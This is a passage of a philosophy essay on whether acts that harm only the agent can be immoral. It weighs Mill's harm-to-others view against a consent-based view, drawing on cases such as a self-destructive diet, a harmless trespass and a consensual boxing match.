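# Harm to others and consent as the line between immoral and imprudent acts

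## The question and the terms it uses

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can act immorally by harming only herself. One widely held view is that she cannot, because morality concerns how people treat one another, and someone who ruins her own health or savings is at worst imprudent. Other philosophers hold that people owe duties to themselves, and still others that morality covers everything a person does, including what affects nobody else. The disagreement comes up in arguments about drinking, smoking, gambling, dangerous sports, suicide and diet, and in law, medicine and health economics.

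Ann is a competent adult who lives alone and eats in a way that will probably shorten her life. Her doctor has explained the risk, and she understands it. Nobody pressures her to eat this way, and she pays for the food herself and enjoys it. She has no dependants and has made no promises about her health. Most people would call her diet unwise, and the question is whether eating this way is also morally wrong.

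In 2006, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether each of ten kinds of behaviour was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. According to PLANADVISER (2007), 32% said overeating was morally wrong, and 88% said the same of married people having an affair.

An act is self-regarding if it directly affects only the agent's interests. The details about dependants and promises matter because acts that look self-regarding often turn out not to be. The University of Waterloo's *Self-regarding and other-regarding actions* gives the example of a thrill-seeker who performs stunts in isolated places to avoid endangering others, but has an accident and can no longer work or protect anyone. If he has a child to support, his stunts were never purely self-regarding. Ann has no such child, but it is disputed whether her case, or any case, can exclude every effect on other people.

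### Two versions of the claim that Ann is merely unwise

The claim comes in two forms:

(H) An act is immoral only if it harms others.

(C) An act is immoral only if it harms or intrudes on someone without their valid consent.

Both state a requirement for immorality, but neither implies that every act meeting it is immoral. For example, a shopkeeper who undercuts a rival sets back the rival's interests, but a defender of H can still say that the shopkeeper did nothing wrong.

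H and C both imply that Ann does nothing immoral, H because nobody else is worse off, and C because the one person who bears the damage has agreed to bear it. C is similar to a principle in political philosophy that Saunders proposes in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, which says that society may interfere with people only to prevent "non-consensual harm, regardless of where it falls". C applies the same idea to morality instead of interference, and also covers intrusions that do no harm.

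Whether morality covers only behaviour that directly or indirectly affects others is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* advises against making this limit part of the definition, even if the correct moral theory turns out to entail it. According to the entry, the limit is accepted by Hobbes, Mill and most other philosophers in the English-speaking tradition whom religion did not influence. Timmermann (2006), in *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended*, quotes a philosophical dictionary that includes the limit in the meaning of "morality". If the dictionary were right, anyone who spoke of a moral duty to herself would be misusing the word. Prudence is not part of morality by definition either. The encyclopedia entry points out that all rational people might endorse a code of prudence, and that this alone would not make prudence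 a part of morality.

So "immoral" needs a meaning that leaves the question open. An act is immoral, or morally wrong, if it is open to moral blame, guilt or resentment, and not merely to the charge of foolishness. It is imprudent if it is bad for the agent's own interests over their life, judged by what they knew or should have known. Brown, in *A Plea for Prudence*, describes prudence as a standpoint from which people evaluate things, and Fletcher, in *Taking Prudence Seriously*, takes its subject to be what is good or bad for a person. Prudence in this sense differs from caution, since someone who stays for forty years in a safe job that makes her miserable may be very cautious and quite imprudent. Ann, at sixty and with a failing heart, may well be angry at herself for having been foolish, but it is disputed whether she would also have reason to feel guilty.

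Philosophers on both sides can accept this distinction. Timmermann, who defends duties to oneself, writes that neglecting one's long-term health is clearly imprudent, but that imprudence is not by itself immoral. But in the exchange summarized in Dennett's *Summary of discussion* (1982), several philosophers debated whether failing to care for one's future self is irrational, immoral or some other kind of fault, and Richard Rorty doubted that anyone has to choose between irrationality and immorality.

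### Wrongness, blame, pressure and law

Even if Ann's diet were wrong, it would not follow that she deserves blame, that other people may press her to change, or that the law may stop her. Arguments about self-harm often move from one of these conclusions to another, but each conclusion needs separate support.

Blame depends on the agent as well as the act. The ordinary responses to wrongdoing are resentment, indignation and, towards oneself, guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes R. Jay Wallace's account, which ties holding people responsible to these three responses. An act can be of a kind that invites them even though the person who did it has an excuse. If Ann had started eating this way in the months after a bereavement, a friend might think the eating wrong but not think she deserved blame. Even a friend who thought she did deserve blame might feel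 only worry and not blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* makes a similar distinction in the much graver case of suicide, where one may defend a duty of self-care without wanting to condemn a person who acted in desperation.

Whether other people may press Ann depends partly on who they are. Snedegar (2024), in *Meddlesome Blame and Negotiating Standing*, begins with a teenager who snaps at his parent over a curfew. The boy is blameworthy, but an acquaintance of the family who told him off would be meddling. Snedegar thinks that norms against meddling are most plausible inside close relationships and where wrongdoers harm only themselves. Ann harms only herself, so a colleague who lectures her over lunch may be out of place even if everything he says is true. This is more than a matter of manners, because blame is a kind of interference. People hope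 that it will change what others do, and Snedegar quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that public opinion can be "as effective an instrument of coercion as law". Conversely, it may be acceptable to press Ann even if she is doing nothing immoral. Her sister may plead with her to eat better without supposing that she is.

Whether an act is immoral is also a separate question from whether the law should interfere with it. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is usually wrong, but no sensible legislature would make it a crime. A legislature might tax or restrict some of the things Ann eats for the sake of her health, which would be paternalism (interfering with a person for their own good), without holding that she acts immorally. Under Mill's harm principle, society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Saunders reads the principle as a limit on the reasons that can justify interference,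 one that excludes preventing harmless immorality. Someone can therefore accept the principle, insist that everyone leave Ann alone, and still believe that she is doing wrong, so H does not follow from Mill's principle without further argument.

### Harming someone and wronging someone

Harm is a setback to someone's interests, but philosophers disagree about what to measure the setback against. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes two options. On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual account, she suffers harm if and only if some event leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Suppose a new drug is strengthening Ann's heart, but her diet is slowing the recovery. She has suffered no harm on the temporal account, because she is healthier than she was last year, but she has on the counterfactual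 account, because she would be healthier still on a better diet. Most writers on harm prefer the counterfactual account, though Unruh finds reason to reject it.

To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, and this can happen without harm. In *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, Healey (2017) discusses a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein enters your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as he found it. By any ordinary understanding he has not harmed you, but he has plainly wronged you. It is also possible to harm someone without wronging them. A woman who leaves her partner may hurt him badly and set back his plans for years, but she has not wronged him if she owed him no duty to stay.

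The nap is a problem for H because it appears to be an immoral act that harms nobody. C can account for it because the sleeper intruded without permission. A defender of H might reply that the householder has an interest in controlling who enters the home, which the sleeper set back. Healey has some sympathy with this reply but doubts that our confidence in such cases depends on finding a damaged interest every time. He suggests that people's interests in privacy and control justify a rule against uninvited guests, and that a guest who breaks the rule wrongs the householder even if the intrusion sets back no interest on that occasion.

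H and C differ in the opposite direction when the victim agrees to the injury. If one boxer breaks another's nose in a fair match, he may have acted immorally under H because he harmed someone else, but under C he did not, provided that the other boxer's consent was valid.

### Duties about oneself and duties to oneself

Many duties concern how a person treats herself but are not duties to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on obligations to oneself gives the example of promising a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. A promise to stop smoking works the same way. Suppose Ann promises her friend Ruth that she will quit. The duty is about Ann, because her own lungs are at stake, but she owes it to Ruth. If Ann then smokes, Ruth has a complaint against her. Ruth can also waive the duty, meaning cancel it so that Ann is no longer bound, but Ann cannot waive it herself.

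Timmermann gives the example of a pilot's duty to stay sober, which governs what the pilot drinks but is owed to the passengers. Nobody in the debate denies that such duties exist. They are consistent with H and C, because breaking one can harm other people or expose them to a risk they never accepted.

A duty to oneself is more contentious. A person owes it to herself in the way that Ann owed the other duty to Ruth. Timmermann's test is whether the duty would still hold if the person were cut off from other people forever, which would make it a "desert-island duty". The pilot's duty to stay sober would lapse on the island, but any duty Ann had to herself to look after her health would remain.

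Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to a particular person. Some say that a duty is owed to Ann if it is suitably linked to what is good for her. Others say that it depends on her standing to demand what is due, or on her power to waive the duty. The first view allows fairly easily for a duty to herself, since her own health, for example, is good for her. If owing depends on the power to waive, it is much harder to see how she could be bound by a duty that she can cancel whenever she likes.

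A duty might also be owed to nobody. A person might be morally required to take care of herself even though she would wrong nobody, including herself, by failing to. Someone who believes this can reject H and C while agreeing with the sceptics that people owe nothing to themselves.

### Valid consent

A person who consents agrees to someone else doing a particular thing to them, under some description of it, so a patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to an operation. Valid consent removes a wrong that would otherwise be done, as when a patient's consent makes an incision surgery rather than assault.

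Valid consent has three standard conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* states for medicine. The person must be competent (capable of making the decision), informed about what they are agreeing to, and agreeing voluntarily, without coercion. If a competent adult has not given such consent, a substantial intervention in her body is normally impermissible, even if doctors recommend it and it would do her good. If a surgeon operated on Ann's stomach against her will to curb her appetite, he would wrong her, and her improved health would not justify the operation.

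How much a person must understand to give consent is less clear. A demanding standard requires that she receive full disclosure and understand all of it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a much weaker standard, which requires only that she know that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is being asked to consent to. Some writers also limit what a person can consent to. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, observes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let oneself be killed, however freely a person made it. Whether morality contains a similar limit is one of the main disputes between defenders and critics of C.

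Under C, these conditions apply to Ann's treatment of herself. She is competent, she knows the risk and nobody is forcing her, so her choice to eat as she does counts as permission for the damage it causes. H and C can differ when one of the conditions is not met. If a manufacturer had lied to Ann about what was in her food, the harm would still fall on her alone, and H would still imply that her eating was not immoral. C would no longer guarantee that result, because Ann would be suffering harm to which she had not validly consented. It would be strange to blame her for it, and the obvious wrongdoer is the manufacturer. But under C, unlike H, the morality of self-harm depends on whether the person's choice amounts to valid consent.

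### Four positions

The harm-to-others view, which owes most to Mill, is that Ann does nothing immoral because what she eats leaves nobody else worse off. The consent view is that she does nothing immoral because she is willing, an idea close to the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to a willing person). Defenders of duties to oneself, most famously Kant, hold that a person can wrong herself, so Ann may breach a duty even though nobody else has grounds for complaint. Those who think morality covers the whole conduct of a life hold that how Ann looks after herself is a moral matter, whether or not she owes it to anyone.

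## The view that wrongdoing is harm to others

Mill makes the classic case for the harm-to-others view in *On Liberty* (1859). In the fourth chapter he distinguishes moral vices, such as cruelty, malice, envy, insincerity and the love of domineering over others, from self-regarding faults, such as rashness, obstinacy, self-conceit, living beyond one's means and giving in to "hurtful indulgences". He says these faults are "not properly immoralities" and do not amount to wickedness, however far a person takes them. Ann's way of eating would be a hurtful indulgence.

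Mill allows Ann's acquaintances to consider her a fool and tell her so, and he wishes politeness permitted this more often. They may also avoid her company, though without making a show of it, warn others against her example, and prefer someone else when they have favours to give. He admits that all this can add up to "very severe penalties". But they may not try to make her suffer as a punishment. If Ann had cheated a business partner, they could properly condemn her and, in a grave case, punish her. As things are, she may be an object of pity, perhaps of dislike, "but not of anger or resentment". If immoral acts are those open to blame, guilt or resentment, Mill comes close to saying that Ann's diet is not immoral.

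The person affected may find the difference hard to see. A man whose friends all drop him because he drinks may suffer more than a man who pays a fine for theft. Mill answers that the drinker's losses are the natural consequences of his fault, because his friends are only using their own freedom to choose their company. A colleague who stops asking Ann to lunch may be using that freedom or punishing her, depending on his reasons, and he may not be sure of them himself.

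### Mill's reasons

Mill thinks Ann cares more than anyone else about how her life goes. Apart from people with a strong personal attachment to her, others have only a trifling interest in it, and society's interest is "fractional, and altogether indirect". She also knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than any outsider could. A society that overrules her has to rely on general assumptions about what is good for people, and even a correct assumption is easy to misapply to a life seen only from outside. Mill concludes that the mistakes she makes by ignoring advice are a smaller evil than letting others force her to live as they think best. He adds that an imprudent man already bears, or will bear, "the whole penalty of his error". If Ann is spoiling her life, he thinks others should try to help her avoid the consequences and should not want to spoil it further.

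These are good reasons for leaving Ann alone, but they do not obviously show that she does nothing wrong. A person can be the best judge of her own good and still neglect it, and Ann knows that her diet is bad for her. Suffering the consequences of an act does not make it innocent either. A burglar who breaks his back falling off the roof has still done wrong. Mill could reply that the burglar was trying to take something from someone else, but then he differs from Ann because he had a victim, and it no longer matters who bears the penalty.

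Mill takes self-regarding faults seriously. He ranks the self-regarding virtues "only second in importance, if even second, to the social", and he wants education to cultivate both. He says that adults owe each other help in telling the better from the worse and encouragement to choose the better. He could therefore think that Ann's lack of self-control is a more serious failing than her neighbour's habit of telling small lies to get out of invitations, even though only the neighbour acts immorally. He accepts that self-neglect becomes a moral matter when it leads someone to break a definite duty to others, such as supporting a family, but the moral fault is then the breach of duty.

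### Wrongness or only punishment?

So far Mill has argued mainly about how other people should treat Ann. His account of wrongness links this to whether she does wrong. C. L. Ten's *Moral and Non-Moral Appraisals of Conduct*, on The Victorian Web, quotes the passage from chapter 5 of Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Mill writes that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to suffer some punishment for it, whether from the law, from the opinion of others or from "the reproaches of his own conscience". He adds that we would like people to do some other things, and may even despise them for not doing them, without thinking that they are bound to do them.

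If a wrong act is one that deserves punishment, an argument that Ann deserves none is also an argument that she does no wrong. But the argument would have to rule out punishment by law, opinion and conscience, and *On Liberty* deals mainly with the first two. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, notes that Mill's principle is meant to limit legal penalties and the "moral coercion of public opinion", but not advice or warnings. The principle does not mention conscience. Mill says that nobody is "accountable to his fellow-creatures" for duties to oneself, which leaves open whether Ann might rightly reproach herself.

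Alan Ryan, whose reading Ten describes, believes that Mill did mean to place self-regarding conduct outside morality. In *A System of Logic*, Mill divides the Art of Life into morality, prudence and aesthetics, which deal with the right, the expedient, and the beautiful or noble. According to Ryan, moral judgements concern the harm that people knowingly do to others, and self-regarding conduct falls under prudence and aesthetics. This fits *On Liberty*, where Mill allows only two criticisms of self-regarding conduct, that it is foolish and that it shows low taste.

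David Lyons, another reader of Mill whom Ten discusses, takes conscience to be the basic sanction. On his reading, an act is wrong if guilt about it would be warranted. Law and public disapproval are further sanctions, worth using only when the stakes are high. But people's consciences draw largely on a shared moral code, so showing that an act is wrong requires showing that a coercive social rule against it would be justified. Mill judges such rules by their effects on happiness. An act that produces less happiness than the agent could have produced is merely "inexpedient". Ann's diet is probably inexpedient, but it would be wrong only if a social rule against eating like that, backed by shame and guilt, would do more good than harm, and Mill believes that it would not. On this reading, Mill's argument about sanctions does support a conclusion about wrongness, but only through an estimate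 of what a rule would achieve.

Ten argues that this does not protect self-regarding conduct. If happiness is the ultimate standard, a utilitarian should apply sanctions wherever they increase happiness, whether the act is immoral or merely imprudent. Mill could reserve sanctions for immoral acts, but then he would have to count as immoral every act whose punishment would increase happiness. Suppose that shaming people for overeating made them healthier and happier, even allowing for the misery it caused. Ann's diet would then be immoral, although it harmed nobody else.

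Most people who accept H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) go further and think that Ann's act is not the kind that deserves blame, even if blaming her would be useful. Mill's remarks about pity and resentment suit this view better than his utilitarian theory does, because they concern which feelings are appropriate. But he gives little argument for them, and someone who thinks Ann ought to feel guilty is unlikely to be persuaded.

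### How to measure harm

H also needs an account of harm. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, tries several accounts in Mill's principle and finds that none makes it plausible. One of Holtug's cases shows why many philosophers prefer the counterfactual account to the temporal one. Ben is in pain, and his welfare is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The pain is about to pass, which would raise his welfare to 70, but Carl makes sure that the pain continues. Ben is no worse off than he was before, so on the temporal account he has suffered no harm. On the counterfactual account he has been harmed, because he is 30 points worse off than he would have been, and this seems right.

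On the counterfactual account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and the size of the harm is the difference in her welfare. Good and bad effects count together, so an operation that lowers a patient's welfare by 5 points through pain and raises it by 20 through better health does her no harm overall. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) also gives a version for harm in a particular respect, on which the operation harms her because it causes pain. Alastair Norcross has argued that no act really harms anyone, since any act can be better for a person than one alternative and worse than another. *Some acts really harm* defends the standard counterfactual account against him.

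H is more plausible if it says that an act is immoral only if it harms others or puts them at risk of harm. Holtug imagines a doctor who gives a research subject a drug with an even chance of curing or killing her, and it happens to cure her. Suppose her welfare would be 60 without the drug, 90 if it cured her and 0 if it killed her. Her expected welfare with the drug is 45, so the doctor exposed her to an expected loss of 15 points, even though she ended up 30 points better off. Few people would say that the lucky result made the experiment acceptable.

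Omissions are harder to deal with. Mill lists "selfish abstinence from defending them against injury" among the things that deserve moral condemnation, and the counterfactual account can count a refusal to help as harm. If you walk past an injured motorist you could easily have saved, he is far worse off than if you had stopped. But the account also implies that you harm a stranger by not buying her a Caribbean cruise, if the cruise would have raised her well-being from 60 to 65.

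Holtug considers limiting harm to what people actively do, but then a doctor who refuses for no reason to give a dying patient antibiotics does no harm. Another proposal is to count only the loss of benefits that would have come from someone other than the person acting. That explains why you harm a stranger if you intercept a cruise ticket her mother has posted to her, but not if you merely decline to buy her one. But it also implies that you harm her if you persuade her mother to give the money to Oxfam instead, and that the doctor who withholds the antibiotics still does no harm.

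Counting too much as harm need not make H false. H is only the claim that immoral acts harm someone, so a defender can accept that refusing to buy the cruise is a harm and deny that it is immoral. An immoral act that harmed nobody would refute H. In *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib describes an act that fits this description on the counterfactual account. C breaks one of V's legs, but if C had not done so, D would have broken both. If V would be at 55 with one broken leg and at 35 with two, C's attack leaves V 20 points better off than he would otherwise have been. The counterfactual account then implies that C did not harm V, and H implies that C did nothing immoral.

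One way to avoid this result is to drop the comparison and say that an act harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain or injury. C then harms V, whatever D would have done. But *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm* (Folland 2022) describes an organization that contaminates a city's water supply, making some well-off residents slightly less healthy. The organization has surely harmed these residents, but this account misses the harm because none of them ends up in a bad state.

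### Harm without wrong, and wrong without harm

Suppose you and a rival apply for the same job, and she gets it because she is better qualified. You are worse off than you would have been with the job, but she hasn't wronged you, since you had no right to it. Saunders, in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms*, argues that Mill regarded such losses as real harms. Mill writes in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* that people pursuing a legitimate object often cause "pain or loss to others", and that harm to others does not always justify interference. He calls trade a social act, which society has the authority to regulate, and he defends free trade for its benefits, not because it harms nobody. According to Saunders, Mill was willing to let the law regulate procreation, partly because more workers would mean lower wages.

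Your rival for the job, like the shopkeeper who undercuts a competitor, is not a counterexample to H, but her case shows how little H explains. If she had got the job by forging her references, you might have lost the same 15 points, and she would have wronged you. The difference lies in how she caused the loss, which H does not take into account.

Arthur Ripstein's case of the uninvited nap challenges the view more directly. A stranger who sleeps in your bed without permission wrongs you but does not affect your welfare. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein argues that the harm principle fails to account for a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. He proposes replacing it with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over his body and mind. *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* rejects both principles as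 a basis for the criminal law but allows that each contains part of the truth.

Ripstein argues against a principle about state power, and a defender of Mill could reply that the law should overlook harmless naps. That reply doesn't defend H, because a nap can be too trivial for the courts and still be wrong. A more promising reply is that the stranger risked harming you, since you might have come home and been terrified. But most people would think that he should have stayed out even if he knew you were abroad and had taken every precaution.

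H also depends on who counts as "others". In *Social Philosophy*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines John Doe, who enjoys torturing dogs to death. After his landlady finds out and the shock puts her in hospital, Doe buys a remote ranch where no other person will see or hear anything. If only people count, Doe no longer harms anyone, and H implies that he does nothing immoral. Feinberg prefers to extend the harm principle to animals, though people kill animals and put them to work in ways that would plainly be harm if done to human beings. As a compromise, he recognizes one supreme interest of animals, in not suffering cruelly or wantonly inflicted pain, and counts only violations of that interest as harm to them. H then implies that Doe acts immorally, but "cruelly or wantonly" is already a moral description of what he does.

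### Harm as a wrongful setback

Feinberg later made wrongness part of the definition of harm. In *Harm to Others* (1984), as quoted by Tahzib, he writes that "a harm is a wrongfully set-back interest". For Feinberg, a setback is wrongful if another person's conduct causes it and violates a right. A rival who fairly wins a job you wanted sets back your interests but does not harm you, because she violates no right of yours. Feinberg uses fifteen "mediating maxims" to identify the setbacks that count. These exclude trivial losses, passing disappointments, mere offence, setbacks to wicked or morbid interests, and injuries to which the victim consented.

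The definition handles fair competition well, but it is less clear what it implies about the nap. The stranger violated your right to decide who enters your home, but it is hard to find an interest that he set back. If your interest is in being well off, he did not set it back, so he did not harm you and H still gives the wrong answer. H gives the right answer if we count your interest in controlling your home. But anyone who enters without permission sets back that interest just by violating the right, so the harm is nothing more than the violation.

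H may also be circular. On Feinberg's definition of harm, H is the view that an act is immoral only if it wrongfully sets back someone else's interests. To apply this, we must already know which setbacks are wrongful, and people usually decide that by appealing to harm. Tahzib argues that definitions of this kind make the harm principle redundant or nearly so, because a theory of rights explains which setbacks are wrongful, and calling them "harmful" only restates the result. Suppose that Ann's neighbour is upset by what she eats and says that she is harming him. On Feinberg's definition, his claim is true only if he has a right that she eat differently. He surely has no such right, but we know that independently of H.

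Tahzib uses Joseph Raz's work to show how broadly harm can be defined. Raz holds that we can harm someone by denying him what he is due. He also believes that the government has a duty to give people worthwhile options in life. On his view, a government that neglects this duty harms its citizens, so laws that fulfil it are consistent with the harm principle. Tahzib points out that a supporter of seat-belt laws could argue similarly from a duty to protect people against their own lapses. Even a defender of the Inquisition could try this argument, by appealing to people's interest in avoiding damnation. Tahzib thinks that some constraints must rule out the Inquisition, but that many rival theories would remain compatible with the principle.

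H still has some content on Feinberg's definition, because it implies that every immoral act sets back the interests of someone other than the agent. Defenders of duties to oneself deny this. The circularity is a bigger problem for H than for Feinberg, who was writing about the criminal law. A legislator can rely on an independent view of which acts are wrong and use the harm principle to decide which of them to punish, without having a complete moral theory. H, however, is supposed to help explain why Ann's diet is not wrong.

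In The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Ten finds a related idea in Mill, who does not count people's displeasure at others' conduct as harm, not even as a small harm that the value of liberty outweighs. Ten begins with R. M. Hare's proposal that to harm people is to frustrate their desires, which implies that a Jewish man going about his daily business harms the Nazis who want him dead. Mill cannot have accepted this proposal, since he writes that conduct may be harmless to others even though they think it "foolish, perverse, or wrong".

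Ten suggests that Mill's idea of harm centres on breaking the rules that a society needs in order to survive. Ten draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that people who are vulnerable, roughly equal in strength and short of resources cannot live together without rules about violence, property and promises. On this view, the stranger who naps in your bed does harm because he breaks a rule about property. But a society needs only some set of property rules, not any particular one. It could function well with a custom that travellers may sleep in empty houses. Ten concludes that Mill has to compare the existing rules with better ones, and would choose between them by their effects on happiness. Whether the nap is harmful then depends partly on which rules we ought to have.

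### Does the view need a complete theory of harm?

Holtug's main objection is that the harm principle fails to protect liberty unless something limits what counts as harm. For example, a person may be distressed by the thought of other people's private sex lives. Hedonists, who identify welfare with pleasant experience, must count this distress as a loss of welfare. On desire theories, the distress frustrates a desire if the person wants not to be distressed. Any plausible list of objective goods and evils will also include unpleasant feelings among the evils. So the choice of a theory of welfare does not solve the problem.

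Holtug next considers counting only large losses, but it seems arbitrary to let the state use force to prevent a loss of 100 units but not one of 99. A sliding scale, on which harsher coercion requires a greater loss, reduces this difficulty, but small losses to many people can still add up. Holtug's example is Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*. If enough Muslims each suffered a little because of it, their combined loss could be large enough for the principle to permit a ban, which is the kind of interference its supporters want it to rule out. Similarly, if a newspaper wrote about Ann's diet and 10,000 readers each lost a hundredth of a point through disgust, the total loss would be 100 points, and H would no longer guarantee that she did nothing immoral.

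Holtug thinks that refusing to add up such tiny losses is hard to defend. A pain in one person seems no worse than a very slightly milder pain in a hundred people, and that seems no worse than a still milder pain in two hundred more. Repeating the comparison leads to the conclusion that the first pain is no worse than slight discomfort in a huge number of people. This assumes that "no worse than" carries over from each comparison to the next, which some philosophers dispute. Holtug also considers definitions of harm that include moral judgements, as Feinberg's does, and finds that they do not rescue the principle either.

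Folland replies that such cases do not refute the harm principle. Harm is only a necessary condition for interference, so even if you harm a stranger by not buying her a cruise, there may be other reasons why the state should not make you buy one. Folland accepts that the counterfactual account gives the wrong result in other cases, such as the robbery of a homeless woman whom the robber's accomplice would have robbed anyway. But the mistake may be in the account of harm rather than in the principle. We can be sure that the robbery was harmful without a theory that explains why.

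Folland also objects to the demand for a complete theory of harm because, if the harm principle needs a problem-free definition, so do many other principles. For example, many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and they discuss this at length without first settling what harm is. Fiona Woollard, who defends the view, says that it is enough to recognize "paradigm cases of harm".

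Tahzib finds the comparison unconvincing. Woollard spends more than seventy pages on the distinction between doing and allowing, the central idea in her principle. Defenders of the harm principle owe a comparable account of harm, since their principle depends on it. Tahzib adds that people agree that broken bones and stolen purses count as harm but disagree about offensive speech, failures to rescue, trespass and injuries to which the victim consented.

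Folland seems to be right that a bad definition of harm does not show that H is false, and nobody needs a definition to see that Ann is not breaking her neighbour's bones. But the nap is a case of trespass, and people disagree about whether trespass is always harmful. Defenders of H need an answer because the stranger's conduct seems plainly wrong. If they call it harmful only because it is wrong, they repeat the circularity in Feinberg's definition.

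McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, take a position between Holtug and Folland. They agree with Folland that the harm principle can do without a complete theory of harm, but they think it is uninformative unless we can systematically separate harm from mere annoyance. They base their account of harm on what living things need. One person harms another by causing or prolonging either damage that weakens her capacity to meet her needs or conditions around her that interfere with that capacity. People also need to be able to make judgements about justice and form their own idea of a good life, so interfering with the full and informed use of those abilities is harm too.

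On this account, offence is not in itself harm, however many people feel it, so the newspaper readers' disgust does not count against Ann. C harms V by breaking his leg, whatever D would have done, and the organization that contaminates the water harms the residents whose health it damages. Merely failing to benefit someone is not harm, so nobody harms a stranger by keeping the price of a cruise instead of giving it to them.

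But H still fails on this account, and McLeod and colleagues are not trying to defend it. They say that people can wrong others without harming them, for example by vandalizing their property, and this is one of their reasons for rejecting Mill's claim that only harm to others can justify coercion. They also note that a mild and fleeting pain might not impair anyone's capacity to meet her needs. A man who pinches a stranger on a train for his own amusement may therefore do her no harm, though he wrongs her. Pain cannot be what makes both the pinch and the nap wrong, because the nap does not hurt. A more obvious common feature is that nobody agreed to either.

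## The view that wrongdoing needs an unwilling victim

On the consent view, the pinch and the nap are wrong because the victim did not agree, and Ann is innocent because she did. Its defenders hold C (an act is immoral only if it harms or intrudes on someone without their valid consent). The idea behind C is much older than Mill.

### From Aristotle to Mill

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether anyone can willingly suffer injustice. He first supposes that to act unjustly is to harm someone voluntarily, knowing whom one is harming, with what, and how. On this definition, a person who lacks self-control and knowingly harms himself would treat himself unjustly and suffer it willingly. Aristotle therefore adds that the harm must be contrary to the victim's wish, so a person can willingly suffer harm but not injustice. His example is Glaucus in Homer, who was not treated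 unjustly when he gave Diomedes gold armour worth a hundred oxen for bronze armour worth nine.

Aristotle's addition does not deal with people who lack self-control as neatly as he seems to think. He says that they act contrary to their own wishes, because they do what they think they should not do. But then the harm they do themselves is also contrary to their wishes, so they seem to fit the amended definition. Suppose Ann ate as she does only because she gave in every evening to cravings she had resolved that morning to resist. It would be hard to say whether she was a willing victim.

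Later in the same book, at 1138a, Aristotle discusses a man who stabs himself in anger. The law forbids this, so the man acts unjustly towards the state, but not towards himself, because "he suffers voluntarily, but no one is voluntarily treated unjustly". Aristotle still thinks that the man acts against right reason and that the state is entitled to dishonour him. C is a bolder claim, because it implies that willing self-harm is immoral only if it also harms or intrudes on someone who has not agreed.

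Aristotle also argues, without appealing to willingness, that injustice always involves more than one person, because the same person cannot gain and lose the same thing at the same time. Nobody can steal his own property or break into his own house. At most there is a metaphorical justice between the parts of a person's soul, like the justice between a ruler and a subject. If this argument is sound, a man who harms himself does himself no injustice, whether he does it on purpose or by mistake. The argument from willingness applies only if he does it on purpose. On either argument, Ann does herself no injustice, since she knows what she is doing.

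Under Roman law, if a son agreed to let someone sell him, his father could sue for the insult to himself, but the son could not, because he had consented. The general rule is the maxim *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to someone who consents"). Saunders points out that *injuria* means a wrong, not a harm, so a boxer who breaks his nose in a fight he agreed to is still harmed, even if he isn't wronged.

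Hobbes gives a version of the maxim in *Leviathan* (1651), under the heading *Nothing Done To A Man, By His Own Consent Can Be Injury*. He writes that whatever one does to a man in accordance with his will, "signified to the doer", is no injury to him. This follows from Hobbes's view, in Part I of *Leviathan*, that justice consists in keeping valid covenants. The doer breaks no covenant if he never agreed to hold back, and if he did agree, the other man's expressed willingness releases him. Hobbes requires the man to show that he is willing, which raises a question about people who harm themselves, since they have nobody to show it to.

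The maxim survives in the law of negligence, where it usually concerns risks. *Volenti non fit injuria* (Anggadol, 2026) describes it as a complete defence in Canadian personal injury law, though one that rarely succeeds. In *Morris v Murray*, the English Court of Appeal rejected the claim of a man who had gone flying with a drunken pilot, because he had accepted the danger, even though he had not agreed to crash. Ann is more like this passenger than like a patient who agrees to an incision. She agrees to the meals and the risk, but she would not agree to a heart attack.

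According to *Consent and Normativity*, nearly all philosophers agree that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. They agree less on whether it always does. Schaber (2020), in *The Volenti Maxim*, argues that some duties do not depend on consent, and that violating such a duty wrongs even someone who validly consented.

In the introductory chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill describes a sphere of conduct in which society has at most an indirect interest. It includes whatever affects only the agent, and also whatever affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". Without the consent provision, two adults boxing would fall outside this sphere, because each is plainly harming the other.

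### Saunders's reformulation of the harm principle

Saunders thinks that Mill could have relied on consent alone. People normally consent to the harm they knowingly do themselves, so a principle that protects consensual harm already covers most self-regarding conduct, and needs no separate clause for it. Saunders divides actions in two ways, by who bears the harm and by whether those who bear it consent. This gives four kinds of case:

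| | Everyone harmed consents | Someone harmed does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the agent is at risk** | Ann eats badly, knowing the danger | A walker steps onto a bridge, not knowing it is unsafe |
| **Others are at risk** | Two boxers fight a fair match | A man attacks a stranger in the street |

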